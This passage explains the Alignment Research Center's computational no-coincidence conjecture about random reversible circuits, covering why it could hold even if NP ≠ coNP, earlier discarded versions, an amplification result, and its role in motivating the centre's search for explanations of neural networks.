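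This tolerance for mistakes is also why the conjecture could be true even if NP ≠ coNP. Deciding whether a circuit has property $P$ is coNP-complete. To see why, take a logical formula on $n$ bits $x$ and build a circuit on three blocks of bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The circuit leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged and flips every bit of $z$ if the formula is false for $x$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when the formula is true. The circuit therefore has property $P$ exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (The centre's post has "satisfiable" here by mistake.)

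A verifier that never made mistakes would provide short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, so NP would equal coNP. But $V$ can accept every circuit that visibly has this form, without determining whether the formula is satisfiable. It will be wrong about many of them, but they are a negligible share of random circuits. Even if NP ≠ coNP, there could still be a verifier whose mistakes are confined to rare, structured circuits.

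If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true as long as very few random circuits have property $P$. Disproving the conjecture for such a property would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

### Objections and partial results

One objection is that some properties may have no explanation shorter than a check of every input, and the centre accepts that its conjecture could be false. It had discarded two earlier versions. The first concerned circuits that always output 1, but many random circuits do that, and a verifier could spot most circuits that don't by trying a few inputs. The second concerned circuits that never output all zeros. Sampling doesn't settle whether a circuit has this property, but ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions, while reversible ones probably do.

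A clever verifier might also satisfy the current version of the conjecture without using anything that resembles an explanation. The centre thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason like this than to be false for an uninteresting reason. It also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a verifier that appears to work.

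*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, the 99 percent can be raised as close to 100 percent as desired, counting only random circuits that lack property $P$. The argument translates each circuit $C$ into a second circuit that has the property unless the original verifier wrongly accepts $C$. A stricter verifier accepts $C$ only if the original accepts both circuits. Every circuit with the property still passes, and the second check catches some of the wrongly accepted circuits, assuming the translation doesn't turn nearly all of them into circuits that the original verifier also wrongly accepts.

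Repeating this step reduces the share of mistakes further, but the limit on the running time grows exponentially as that share shrinks. If this limit grew slowly enough, the verifier could eliminate every mistake, and NP would equal coNP. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. One of the conjecture's proposers replied that the stronger version seems plausible with exponential growth, but saw no particular reason to believe the additional assumption.

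Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had property $P$, because the property would no longer be a surprising coincidence. He thinks this is very unlikely.

The conjecture concerns logic gates, and proving it would not explain any trained network. The centre formulated it in 2023 and, according to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, had not worked on it directly for some time before publishing it. The centre still relies partly on the conjecture to justify its search for explanations of neural networks. If the conjecture proved false, the centre might stop believing that such explanations always exist and change its research direction.
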